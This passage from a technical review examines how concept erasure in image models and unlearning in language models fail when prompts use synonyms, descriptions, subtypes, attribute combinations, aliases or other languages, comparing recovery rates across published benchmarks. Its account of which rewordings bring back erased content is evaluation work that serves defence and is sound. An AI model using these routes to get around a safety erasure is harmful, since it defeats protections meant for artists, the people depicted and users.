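In the other domains the original model often fails on descriptions, so raw scores are even less informative. For painters' styles, the original model produces the style in only 18.6% of pictures prompted with short descriptions, so it already scores 81.4. MACE reduces that rate to 11.6%, which raises the score to 88.4 but leaves normalised recovery at 62%. With names, MACE scores 96.4 and normalised recovery is about 5%. The table gives normalised recovery for the other domains, again calculated here from the scores of Wei and colleagues. Each cell shows the figure for names, then for short descriptions.

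| Domain | Base rate | Recovery after MACE | After ESD | After UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painters' styles | 67.8%, 18.6% | 5%, 62% | 3%, 35% | 7%, 45% |
| Brand logos | 42.7%, 20.0% | 24%, 66% | 23%, 74% | 15%, 69% |
| Inappropriate content | 52.9%, 24.7% | 35%, 85% | 37%, 69% | 71%, 88% |
| Celebrities | 89.7%, 4.0% | 3%, 53% | 4%, 20% | 0.3%, 8% |

CA does erase the names of styles, so it can be judged on them. Its recovery is 20% for names and 73% for short descriptions, the same pattern as for the other methods.

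A style is harder to define than an object. EMMA's long description of Van Gogh mentions starry nights, sunflowers, cypress trees and thick brushwork. A model that follows it will produce something like a Van Gogh, regardless of what it has retained about the painter. Someone protecting a living artist would count that picture as a failure of erasure, but someone who only wanted the model to stop imitating on request might not. EMMA measures erasure by resemblance, using a classifier that sorts pictures into 129 styles.

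For inappropriate content, recovery is already high with names. "Violence" and "shocking" each cover many more kinds of pictures than "dog" does, so an edit targeting a single word removes much less of the content. UCE barely affected this domain, so the difference between 71% and 88% reflects weak erasure more than rewording.

The celebrity scores from short descriptions, 97.9 for MACE and 99.7 for UCE, mean very little because the 4% base rate left almost nothing to remove, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. The base rate was low partly because they kept descriptions from which the original model couldn't draw the celebrity, although they had dropped celebrities it couldn't draw from their names. They asked ChatGPT to describe distinctive traits, career highlights or cultural impact, and a list of someone's films gives Stable Diffusion 1.4 very little information about that person's face.

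Dividing these figures by the base rate doesn't make them reliable. An average of 4% over 50 people could come from two people whom the model draws every time and 48 whom it never draws, and MACE's 53% would then be based on only two people. A company that wanted to keep celebrities out of Stable Diffusion 1.4 could mostly ignore short descriptions, because the model was already bad at drawing people from them.

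### Synonyms that work in the original model

One way to avoid the celebrity problem is to test each phrase on the unedited model first. Bui, Vu and colleagues did this in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) for the ten object classes of Imagenette, a set of easily recognised pictures that includes churches, garbage trucks and French horns. They collected synonyms from ChatGPT, a thesaurus and image searches, then generated pictures from each one with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They kept a synonym only if the right class was among a classifier's top five predictions for more than half of its pictures.

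Many of the surviving synonyms still fail if only the classifier's top prediction counts. The unedited model then succeeds in 58.5% of pictures from synonyms, compared with 78.0% from names. If any of the top five predictions counts, the figures are 92.5% and 97.6%. For pictures from "cassette deck", the class "cassette player" was never the top prediction but was among the top five 95% of the time. Even the name "cassette player" succeeds in only 5.4% of pictures by the stricter measure, so some of the failures are due to the classifier.

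The looser measure is also flawed because it accepts neighbouring classes. When Bui and colleagues had the original model draw 500 churches, the classifier listed "monastery" among its ten best guesses for 445 of them. The list of synonyms also wrongly includes "Welsh springer spaniel" for the English springer, which is a different breed. A model that has lost one breed should still be able to draw the other.

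Bui and colleagues erased five classes at a time and then used both names and synonyms as prompts. Dividing their published rates by those of the unedited model gives these recoveries, counting only the classifier's best guess:

| Method | Recovery from names | Recovery from synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0% | 0.3% |
| MACE | 0.9% | 3% |
| ESD | 6% | 15% |
| CA | 2% | 27% |
| AGE | 2% | 36% |

CA erased objects almost completely here, which supports the suspicion that its settings caused its failure in EMMA. Its erasure was also much weaker for synonyms. With five guesses allowed, the gap for MACE is also wider, at 2% versus 17%.

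UCE's row is weak evidence of concept-level erasure because the edits badly damaged the model, and a model that draws hardly anything will pass any test of synonyms. Each edit was supposed to leave the other five classes alone, but after UCE the classifier recognised those in 23.4% of pictures, down from 78.0%. When Bui and colleagues erased 25 concepts at once, UCE's model could no longer draw recognisable fruit.

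AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure), Bui and colleagues' own method, is at the other extreme. During training, it searches for a close neighbour to replace each target, such as a moving van for a garbage truck. It preserved non-target classes far better than the other methods did, at 73.6%. But it also has a term that keeps the output for the chosen neighbour unchanged, which probably protects the target's synonyms too, since they lie in the same region.

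A further experiment by Bui and colleagues shows how close synonyms are to names inside the model. They had AGE select its replacements from ChatGPT's lists of similar things, and for "church" it selected words like "chapel" and "shrine". The edit mostly swapped one word for another, and the model kept drawing churches. Across the five erased classes, the target was missing from the classifier's five best guesses in only 42% of pictures, compared with 93% when AGE selected from the class names of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

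### EraseBench

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies damage to neighbouring concepts, but its benchmark, EraseBench, also includes paraphrases. The paper tests ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and uses CLIP to evaluate the images. AdvUnlearn alternates between training on ESD's objective and searching for prompts that bring the target back. Receler also trains against adversarial prompts.

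Averaged over ten objects, recovery for MACE was 18% from names and 42% from paraphrases, compared with 28% and 56% for ESD and 48% and 76% for UCE. Receler had the lowest rates, at 9% and 22%. AdvUnlearn almost matched Receler on names, at 10%, but reached 43% on paraphrases, so training against adversarial prompts did not by itself eliminate the gap between names and paraphrases.

Many of the paraphrases are subtypes rather than synonyms, and the SEE benchmark tests subtypes more systematically. The paraphrases for "cat" are "kitten", "tabby" and "British shorthair". If cats are the target, all three should disappear anyway. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the prompted concept after Amara and colleagues erased "cat". It includes "tiger" as a related concept that should have survived.

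| Model | Cat | Kitten | Tabby | British shorthair | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| ESD | 14% | 29% | 38% | 47% | 94% |
| UCE | 47% | 73% | 56% | 64% | 90% |
| MACE | 7% | 31% | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19% | 87% | 19% | 37% | 99% |
| Receler | 5% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 27% |

AdvUnlearn suppressed tabbies as effectively as cats but left kittens almost untouched. An average over the three paraphrases would hide this difference, and no obvious property of the words predicts it. Receler suppressed all the cats and most of the tigers.

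The usual pattern reversed for seals. After ESD, UCE and MACE each erased "seal", CLIP classified 67% to 74% of the pictures generated from that word as seals, up from 53% before. For pictures of fur seals, the share fell from 95% to between 53% and 58%. "Seal" also means a stamp, and perhaps the edits removed more of the stamps than of the animals. If the original model handles a name badly, that name is a poor choice both as the input for an edit and as the baseline for a test.

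Amara and colleagues also tried to protect neighbouring concepts by putting them on a preserve list. As they added animals such as the tiger and the panther to the list, the erased cat gradually reappeared in the sample pictures. UCE's formula predicts this effect.

For painters, the paraphrases describe a style, such as a sunflower field with swirling brushstrokes in the manner of Post-Impressionism. Recovery after ESD rises from 21% with names to 77% with these descriptions, and after MACE from 28% to 45%. But the unedited model succeeds with 81% of the descriptions, compared with 19% in EMMA. CLIP may have measured only whether each picture matched the description, in which case a generic Post-Impressionist sunflower field would count as leakage of Van Gogh. EMMA's classifier had to identify the painter, so its figures are better evidence about styles.

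### How well the tests agree

Four tests, including the synonym test by MACE's developers, compare names with variants for the same three methods. Each cell gives normalised recovery from names, then from variants. The ESD figures in the first row are for ESD-x.

| Test | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE's developers, ten classes | 27%, 38% | 14%, 28% | 9%, 13% |
| EMMA, 79 objects | 11%, 30% | 18%, 34% | 1.5%, 16% |
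| Imagenette synonyms, best guess | 6%, 15% | 0%, 0.3% | 0.9%, 3% |
| EraseBench, ten objects | 28%, 56% | 48%, 76% | 18%, 42% |

Recovery is higher from variants in all twelve cells, despite different detectors, prompts and target concepts. This is good evidence that these edits act more strongly on the name than on other words for the same thing. ESD-u was an exception in the first test, with 19% for both. The size of the effect is much less certain. UCE's recovery from variants ranges from 0.3% to 76%, so the choice of test matters more than the choice of method. The first and last tests used CLIP to classify the pictures. When Wei and colleagues compared detectors on edited models, CLIP's labels scored 0.51 against human labels, compared with 0.68 for the detector they chose.

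Only EMMA tests full descriptions of objects on any scale, and ChatGPT wrote all of them. A chatbot's one-sentence description of a dog is usually more sentimental than an ordinary user's. Someone trying to get around an erasure would also try several wordings and keep whichever worked, so average leakage understates what they can get. If every picture from a short description had a 23.6% chance of showing the object, MACE's average in EMMA, ten attempts would produce at least one such picture 93% of the time. Ten attempts with the name, at 1.4% each, would do so 13% of the time. Objects differ, so the 93% is probably too high for some and too low for others.

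All these rewording comparisons use Stable Diffusion 1.4, apart from FMN's results on version 2.1. Both models are far behind the image generators people use in late 2026, and the tests can't show whether an edit blocks a description that the unedited model already failed to understand. A model that could identify a celebrity from a sentence about their career would produce the right person from descriptions much more often before editing, so an edit that acted mainly on the name could leave many more descriptions that still work.

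## Image tests with subtypes, attributes and combinations

A prompt can also get around an erasure by being more specific than the erased phrase. If "bird" is erased, a prompt can keep the word and add an attribute, as in "a red bird", or replace it with a subtype, as in "a pigeon". Ordinary users often type such prompts without trying to evade the erasure.

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) introduces the main test of these prompts, SEE (Side Effect Evaluation). It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 superclasses, such as vehicles, animals and furniture. Each object appears alone and with every combination of size (small, medium, large), colour (red, green, blue) and material (wooden, rubber, metallic). Any attribute can be left out, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. Some describe unusual objects, such as "a small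 green wooden elephant".

Saha and colleagues applied six methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, MACE, SPM, AdvUnlearn and RECE, which calculates new cross-attention matrices much as UCE does. They generated four pictures per prompt, or 20,224 per model. They then used four verifiers to check for the target. One was CLIP, used as a classifier, and the others were models that answer questions such as "Is there a car in the image?"

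### Adding an adjective

The table shows CLIP's results after single objects were erased. The middle columns cover prompts for the erased object, nearly all of which include attributes. The last column shows how often the model could still draw everything else.

| Model | Erased object appears | Normalised recovery | Other objects appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | | 92.2% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 25% | 57.6% |
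| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 27% | 54.9% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 31% | 55.5% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 32% | 66.9% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 35% | 53.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 37% | 53.3% |

The other three verifiers give similar results, and across all four the erased object appeared in 23% to 35% of pictures. Every one of these prompts contains the erased word, so these edits don't fully achieve even name-level erasure. In one set of sample pictures, all the methods stopped the model from drawing a bird for "a bird", but it still drew one for "a red bird".

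This probably happens because "bird" has a different vector after "red" than it has alone. The erased object came back more often as prompts gained attributes and as their embeddings moved away from the name's, roughly as UCE's formula predicts. EMMA's results fit this explanation less well, since MACE's recovery from run-together words such as "cutecat" was only 3%. Separate adjectives may change the vectors more, but the two benchmarks also use different detectors.

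An appendix lists forks, beds and toasters as the easiest objects to erase, and cars, couches and teddy bears as the hardest. Much of this difference existed before any edit. The unedited model produced the first three in about 38% of pictures and the last three in more than 95%. After MACE, a fork appeared in 15.7% of pictures and a teddy bear in 77.2%, a ratio of about five to one. Dividing by the base rates gives recoveries of 42% and 79%, so teddy bears are still harder to erase, but the gap is smaller.

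The last column of the table shows that erasing one object reduced the model's ability to draw the others by between a quarter and two-fifths, with the heaviest losses among closely related objects. The damage can also extend to objects that share an attribute with the erased one. After "blue couch" was erased, none of the edited models could draw a blue chair.

When a prompt contains two objects and one has been erased from the model, the erased object's adjective may be applied to the other, which Saha and colleagues call attribute leakage. They tested prompts such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant" on models from which they had erased the couch. The original model gave the second object the first one's attribute in 35% of pictures, and the edited models did so in 52% to 61%. In one case, the attention for "wooden" moved from an erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a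 wooden bird.

When an erased couch still appeared in an image, the attention for the word "couch" was scattered over the background in the attention maps. MACE's training pushes attention off the object's outline, but a model can apparently meet that objective and still draw the object, presumably using other layers.

### Erasing 63 variants

To remedy this, Saha and colleagues also erased "red couch", "large couch" and the other 61 attribute variants. When they erased all the variants at once, the models kept generating couches. Erasing them one after another worked much better, although RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects.

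Saha and colleagues did not test why the order matters, but for UCE the algebra suggests a reason. Suppose the name's embedding has length 1, the weight $\lambda$ that holds the matrix near its old values is 1, and the new output should be zero. One edit then removes half of the old output. Erasing ten nearly identical phrases in a single calculation leaves 1/11 of it, or 9%, because the calculation also holds the matrix near its original values. Erasing them in ten rounds leaves $1/2^{10}$, or 0.1%, because each round holds the matrix near the previous round's result instead. For methods that train the model, the reason may simply be more training, since 63 rounds mean 63 times as much if each variant gets a full training run.

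Under either explanation, if nothing pulls the model back towards its original state, damage to neighbouring concepts should build up along with the erasure. Saha and colleagues compared the two orders only by how often the target appeared. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, warn that erasing many concepts one after another inevitably makes a model worse at drawing things in general. Successive edits may therefore have done better partly because the model had become worse at drawing everything.

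### From "vehicle" to "car"

In the second part of SEE, Saha and colleagues erased the name of a superclass and then prompted for its members, with and without attributes. CLIP then assigned each picture to one of the 11 superclasses. The table gives the range of results across the six methods.

| Erased word | Before | After | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6–95.4% | 96–100% |
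| animal | 92.6% | 89.7–94.8% | 97–102% |
| food | 94.3% | 87.9–93.8% | 93–99% |
| furniture | 97.0% | 89.4–97.0% | 92–100% |
| accessory | 91.7% | 75.4–81.6% | 82–89% |
| indoor | 86.0% | 57.4–62.2% | 67–72% |
| kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9–66.1% | 62–70% |

For the four superclasses left out of the table (outdoor, sports, electronic and appliance), recovery was between 91% and 102%. Erasing "vehicle" or "animal" had almost no effect on cars or dogs. In EraseBench, by contrast, erasing "cat" with MACE brought tabbies down to 18%. A tabby is much closer to the general idea of a cat than a bicycle is to that of a vehicle. UCE's correction removes what the word "vehicle" contributes to a picture, but "car" has its own output, learned from many captions that never mention vehicles.

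Surprisingly, models tested in SEE drew members of an erased superclass more reliably than they drew objects unrelated to a single erased object. After the erasure of one object, such as "cup", they could draw other objects in only 53% to 67% of pictures, but after the erasure of a whole superclass, such as "vehicle", they drew its members in 81% to 84%. This difference must partly reflect the scoring, because CLIP had only 11 labels to choose from and a car that had turned into a truck still counted as a vehicle. But the forced choice doesn't fully explain the result, since models that answered yes-or-no questions found vehicles in 89% to 97% of the pictures.

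Recovery was lower for kitchen and indoor objects, though still above 60%. The kitchen group includes bottles, cups and cutlery, and the indoor group includes clocks, scissors and teddy bears. Both headings name settings rather than kinds of object. Erasing "kitchen" may remove the worktop behind a fork, which would make CLIP less likely to label the picture "kitchen" even though the fork is still there. However, "outdoor" also names a setting, and recovery was almost complete for that group, which includes traffic lights and park benches.

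### Did anyone tell the method about cars?

The superclass test may seem unfair. The engineer typed "vehicle", the objective didn't mention cars, and in the sample pictures the model stopped responding to "vehicle". If the engineer had also wanted to erase cars, they could easily have typed "car".

Saha and colleagues define an erasure as something that must cover the target and everything below it in the hierarchy. A car is a vehicle even if the engineer never named cars when erasing "vehicle", so a company's claim that its model can no longer draw vehicles is false if the model still draws a car.

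The objection is right about the cause of the failure, but it doesn't make the company's claim true. It means the engineer has to list the subtypes. SEE lists eight vehicles, from bicycles to boats, and leaves out trams, tractors and submarines. A longer list would help, but each name on it has the same problems with synonyms and adjectives.

The objection is stronger where the hierarchy is doubtful. SEE counts potted plants and toilets as furniture, and someone who erases "furniture" may well want to keep the plants. (Whether subtypes in general are targets or neighbours is in dispute.) But dogs are clearly animals and cars are clearly vehicles, and "animal" and "vehicle" are among the superclasses with the highest recovery.

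### Using a hierarchy in the edit

A computer can also look the subtypes up. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) do this in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*. Their method, HGSS, leaves the model's weights alone and edits each prompt's embeddings before the model draws anything. It checks the words of the prompt against WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. If the target is "mammal" and the prompt contains "poodle", WordNet lists poodles among the mammals, and HGSS subtracts the poodle's direction from the prompt:

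$$\tilde{c} = \mathcal{E}(p) - \alpha\left(\mathcal{E}(\text{poodle}) - \mathcal{E}(\varnothing)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the text encoder, $p$ the prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty prompt and $\alpha$ the strength of the edit. Another rule stops the method from treating a baseball bat as a mammal. During the early denoising steps, HGSS also adjusts the embeddings to keep adjectives attached to the right nouns.

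On SEE's superclass test, the erased kind appeared in an average of 10% of pictures with HGSS, compared with 81% to 84% for the six earlier methods. For animals, the HGSS rate was 1.6%. Semantic Surgery, the method HGSS builds on, selects words by their CLIP similarity to the target, and its rate was 30%. HGSS did worst on indoor objects (25%) and kitchen objects (19%). Dai and colleagues attribute this to compound nouns, but the lack of a usable WordNet link between "kitchen" and "fork" probably also contributes, since a fork is not a kind of kitchen.

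These low rates came with heavy damage to other concepts. HGSS drew the concepts it should have preserved in only 30% of pictures, about the same as Semantic Surgery. Dai and colleagues caution that they built this test differently from the one for the six earlier methods, so the 30% can't be compared with the earlier 53% to 67%. Still, general damage probably accounts for some of the missing poodles.

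HGSS also still depends on names. It erases the poodle because the prompt contains the word "poodle", so in effect it extends the engineer's list from one word to every term listed under that word in WordNet. This helps with subtypes, but it would do little about a prompt that describes a dog without naming one, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". When WordNet has no entry, as for many brands and painters' styles, HGSS falls back on CLIP similarity.

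Tu and colleagues use a hierarchy for the opposite purpose, to erase particular subtypes while protecting the broader kind. They had noticed that as they erased more celebrities, Stable Diffusion lost the ability to draw a person at all. Their method, SuPLoRA, first groups the targets and has a language model name each group, so jays, macaws and bald eagles come under "bird". Each group then shares one LoRA correction, trained with MACE's attention objective.

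A LoRA correction adds $ABh$ to a layer's output, where $h$ is the input embedding and $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. Before training, SuPLoRA fixes $B$ so that its rows are orthogonal to the main directions in the embeddings of "bird". For an embedding along those directions, $Bh$ is zero, so the correction is zero whatever the values of $A$. The embedding of "macaw" also has components in other directions, so training can still change the layer's output for "macaw".

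Tu and colleagues erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four sexual terms together. The objects to keep included close relatives of the erased ones, such as hummingbirds and toucans. A classifier still found the erased object in 4% of pictures after SuPLoRA and 9% after MACE. MACE did slightly better on the erased celebrities, at 6% versus 7.5% for SuPLoRA. The classifier recognised the objects to keep in 97% of the unedited model's pictures, but in only 65% after SuPLoRA and 51% after MACE, so even the better method lost about a third.

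The test prompts for erased concepts all followed the pattern "a photo of the macaw", so they didn't test whether the model still draws a macaw when the prompt doesn't name it. SuPLoRA deliberately preserves the model's ability to draw birds, and a model that can draw birds may draw a macaw when someone asks for a large blue and yellow bird with a hooked beak, or even just for a bird. Protecting the broader kind therefore conflicts with blocking every prompt that could produce the subtype, and no experiment has measured how strongly.

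### When only the combination is unwanted

Sometimes two concepts are acceptable separately but not together. A publisher might accept pictures of children and of flowers, but not pictures that combine them. Erasing "child" or "flowers" would also remove many acceptable pictures. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, CoGFD, for removing only the combination, a task it calls "concept combination erasing".

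CoGFD starts by looking for other ways to express the combination. One GPT-4 agent takes the phrase "child and flowers" and lists equivalent and more specific pairs, perhaps "kid and blossoms" or "toddler and roses", along with the separate parts. A second agent checks the list for mistakes. The method then trains the model on pairs from the list. Let $D(p)$ be the squared difference between the edited and original models' noise estimates for prompt $p$, added up over the early denoising steps. For a combination $m$ with parts $c_1, \dots, c_k$, training minimises

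$$L = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. The first term shrinks as the edited model departs from the original on "child and flowers". The second grows if it departs on "child" or on "flowers" alone.

Restricting $D$ to the early steps, which fix the picture's layout, makes a large difference. When Nie and colleagues trained on the first quarter of the denoising process, the CLIP score between combination prompts and their pictures fell from 33.1 to 22.4, while the score for the separate parts fell only from 31.4 to 29.8. Training on the last quarter had hardly any effect on the combination's score, leaving it at 31.0. The list of equivalent pairs also matters, since the combination's score fell only to 27.7 without it.

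For their main comparison, Nie and colleagues erased combinations of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in sketch style. They trained each model until a classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in the pictures it generated for that combination. Then they tested prompts that kept one of the two parts, such as a cat in another style or a different object as a sketch. The table shows how often the classifier recognised that part.

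| Model | Shared object | Shared style |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| CA | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| FMN | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

SalUn, which retrains only the weights that respond most to the target, removed sketched cats largely by losing the ability to produce sketches. FMN mostly lost the ability to produce cats. CoGFD kept both abilities, which is strong evidence that a model can lose a combination without losing its parts. The stopping rule is peculiar, though, because it requires the cat to disappear too. A model that produces an oil painting of a cat when prompted with "a cat in sketch style" has already lost the combination, but it would fail this rule. CoGFD's objective has a similar gap, because it rewards any departure from the original picture and doesn't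 specify what should replace it.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether the erasure works for other wordings. For each of ten unwanted themes, such as underage drinking, they erased one combination and generated 495 pictures from 99 others on the same theme. People counted the pictures that still showed the theme, and CoGFD had the lowest count for all ten. However, ChatGPT wrote the test combinations and GPT-4 wrote CoGFD's lists, so the lists may match the test combinations more closely than they would match real users' prompts.

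Combinations can also describe something without naming it. Nie and colleagues found that "a mouse in Disney style" gets Stable Diffusion to draw something close to Mickey Mouse. In their sample pictures, erasing that combination removed the recognisable Mickey. To erase Mickey fully, the edit would also need to cover every other combination that leads to him, and present methods probably don't generalise that far. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, tested erasure on pairs of individually acceptable concepts and found that it helped only locally and could damage the acceptable concepts.

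## Language-model tests with rewording, translation and inference

After the name "Mickey Mouse" is erased from an image model, the prompt "a mouse in Disney style" can still produce him, because the model can still draw mice and the Disney style. Language models allow more of these indirect prompts. Engineers usually want to remove a body of facts from them, such as someone's private details or the plot of a novel, and a user can reach a fact through a nickname, a reworded question, another language or a chain of other facts. A user can also state the fact and ask who it describes, so the prompt need not contain the name.

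### Where the wording enters

An unlearning method for language models usually starts from a forget set, a list of passages or of questions and answers about the target. A forget set includes the name in many sentences, along with all their other words, whereas UCE works from a single vector for "horse".

An early method, *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), did treat names separately. It replaced terms specific to the books, such as the characters' names, with generic ones, and trained the model towards its own predictions for the generic text. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes the other half of the method, which combines the original model's predictions with those of a copy trained further on the target. The list of terms largely determined what the edit covered, much as the engineer's list does in UCE.

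Gradient ascent (GA) is simpler. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right answer, and GA lowers it by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

over the questions $x$ and answers $y$ in the forget set. A logarithm has no lower limit, so this training never reaches an end point, and if it runs too long it wrecks the model. Gradient difference (GradDiff) therefore adds ordinary training on a retain set of facts to keep.

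Negative preference optimisation (NPO) has a built-in brake. It compares the answer's current probability with its probability under the original model, $p_{\theta^*}$, and minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\mu \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, each answer's push on the weights equals GA's push times $2r^\mu/(1+r^\mu)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the factor is 1. With $\mu = 0.1$, the factor falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less likely than before, which for a ten-token answer means that each token has become ten times less likely. SimNPO, a later variant, drops the comparison with the original model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length.

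Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts inside the network. Let $h_\theta$ be the activations at one layer, $x_F$ a token from the forget set and $x_R$ a token from the retain set. RMU minimises

$$\left\|h_\theta(x_F) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\left\|h_\theta(x_R) - h_{\theta^*}(x_R)\right\|^2$$

averaged over tokens. The first term pushes the activations for the forget set towards a meaningless fixed direction $u$ with size $c$, and the second keeps everything else where it was.

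All these losses are computed only on the sentences an engineer supplies. As with ESD, they affect other wordings through shared weights, which is also how they damage the model's other abilities. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, used GA and NPO to remove hazardous knowledge from Qwen3-14B. Both methods cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, from 75% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. A model this badly damaged would pass any test that checks only whether it has forgotten the hazardous knowledge.

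### Aliases and descriptions

Many tests on real people use *RWKU* (2024), a benchmark with 13,131 prompts that check whether a model still reveals facts it should have forgotten about 200 celebrities. About half are fill-in-the-blank sentences and plain questions, and the rest are nine types of adversarial prompts. These include reversed questions and, according to *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), synonym substitution and questions in other languages. Unlearned models leaked more on the fill-in-the-blank and adversarial prompts than on plain questions. Because the adversarial prompts also include role-play and similar tricks, their overall score is weak evidence about the effect of synonyms.

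The benchmark's original scoring uses ROUGE-L, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, point out that such a measure marks "soccer" as wrong if the reference is "association football". An edit that only changes the model's wording will therefore look like forgetting. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) keeps the original scores as a low-compute guide for tuning and for comparison with earlier work, but relies mainly on a language model as judge.

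In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) unlearned people from Llama-3.1-8B and then asked for each person's profile directly, through an alias, through a description, through relationships, or in other languages. For each route, the table gives the share of prompts that worked on the unedited model, followed by normalised recovery for four of the unlearning methods.

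| Prompt | Base rate | OPT-OUT | SimNPO | ReGLU | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 77% | 94% | 110% | 71% | 17% |
| Alias only | 89% | 83% | 99% | 106% | 25% |
| Description only | 70% | 75% | 123% | 117% | 30% |
| Relationship clue | 79% | 70% | 115% | 92% | 20% |
| Other languages | 84% | 84% | 111% | 101% | 39% |

SimNPO had forgotten nothing, so its high figures are not evidence about aliases. The same is true of CA's results in EMMA. OPT-OUT removed little, and it affected the indirect prompts more than the direct one, the reverse of the usual pattern. ReGLU fits the idea of name-level erasure better, since it made direct requests almost a third less effective and left aliases and descriptions as effective as before. But it also raised the model's perplexity on harmless text (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word) by 51%.

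ERUF, Mahmood and colleagues' own method, takes the average activations on prompts about a person, subtracts the average on prompts about other people, and trains the model to suppress the resulting direction. Another loss term penalises the person's name in the output. ERUF did far better than the other methods on every route, though recovery was still higher from indirect prompts than from direct ones. In separate tests it also suppressed musicians who were not meant to be forgotten, and this kind of damage may partly explain its low recovery.

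*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) leaves out names. Each question gives one fact about an unnamed subject, and the model must choose another fact about the same subject from a list. When the subject is a person, the wrong options are facts about other people of the same gender, field and rough period. The task is hard for unedited models too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 78% of the questions about little-known actors when the questions included the name, but only 62% when a description replaced it.

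For their main unlearning test, Maharjan and Liu applied GA, GradDiff and NPO to Qwen3-8B to remove Elon Musk. They tested the edited models only on questions that didn't name Musk and that the original model had answered correctly after working out who the subject was. The edited models still answered 58% to 69% of these questions, and they named Musk in 90% to 94% of cases in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

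This is strong evidence that the model could still get from a description to the name, partly because accuracy also fell, to between 74% and 77%, on similar questions about Musk's neighbours, whom the edits were meant to leave intact. Much of the loss on the Musk questions was therefore probably general damage. The evidence that the edits had removed Musk by name is weaker. The overlap between the model's answers to direct questions and the reference answers fell only from 0.31 to 0.27 after GA and 0.28 after GradDiff, though it fell to 0.11 after NPO.

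By contrast, Llama-3-8B got 35% to 40% of the Musk questions right after the same edits, but it also got only 37% to 52% of those about his neighbours right, so the edits had mostly broken the model.

Maharjan and Liu also unlearned little-known people, whom the edited Qwen never named in its reasoning. It still picked the right fact 60% to 90% of the time. They infer that the model links facts about a person directly to each other rather than through the name. They may be right, but a model that had never read about the person might also choose well, if one fact suggests another that is common in the same kind of career. Only testing such a model could settle the question, and Maharjan and Liu didn't train one.

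### Rewording the question

In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and added short stories and biographies from a second benchmark. Because these authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from fine-tuning. For every model trained on all the facts, Skow and colleagues trained a matching model without the tenth of the facts they planned to remove, so that it had never seen them.

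They then measured how much probability each model gives to the correct answer. Let $p_{\mathrm{FT}}$ be that probability after training on everything, $p_{\mathrm{O}}$ the twin's and $p_{\mathrm{U}}$ the unlearned model's. The access that remains is

$$R = \frac{p_{\mathrm{U}} - p_{\mathrm{O}}}{p_{\mathrm{FT}} - p_{\mathrm{O}}}$$

Normalised recovery is the same formula with $p_{\mathrm{O}}$ set to zero. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, normalised recovery is 33%, but $R$ is 25% because it subtracts the 0.1 probability that a model never trained on the fact would give the answer. This corrects for lucky guesses, at least on average.

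GPT-5.4 reworded the questions in up to 24 ways, from changes of spelling to changes of sentence structure. Questions with a different modal verb gave the correct answer the highest probability in all three model families tested, both before and after unlearning with SimNPO, but their lead shrank. They beat other rewordings of the same question 78% of the time before unlearning and 68% after, so nothing suggests that modal verbs resist unlearning. The share of comparisons won rose from 54% to 58% for questions changed from one sentence form to another, such as from a question to a request, and fell from 52% to 47% for questions with an ordinary synonym. Restructuring a sentence seems to preserve access to the answer slightly better than swapping a word.

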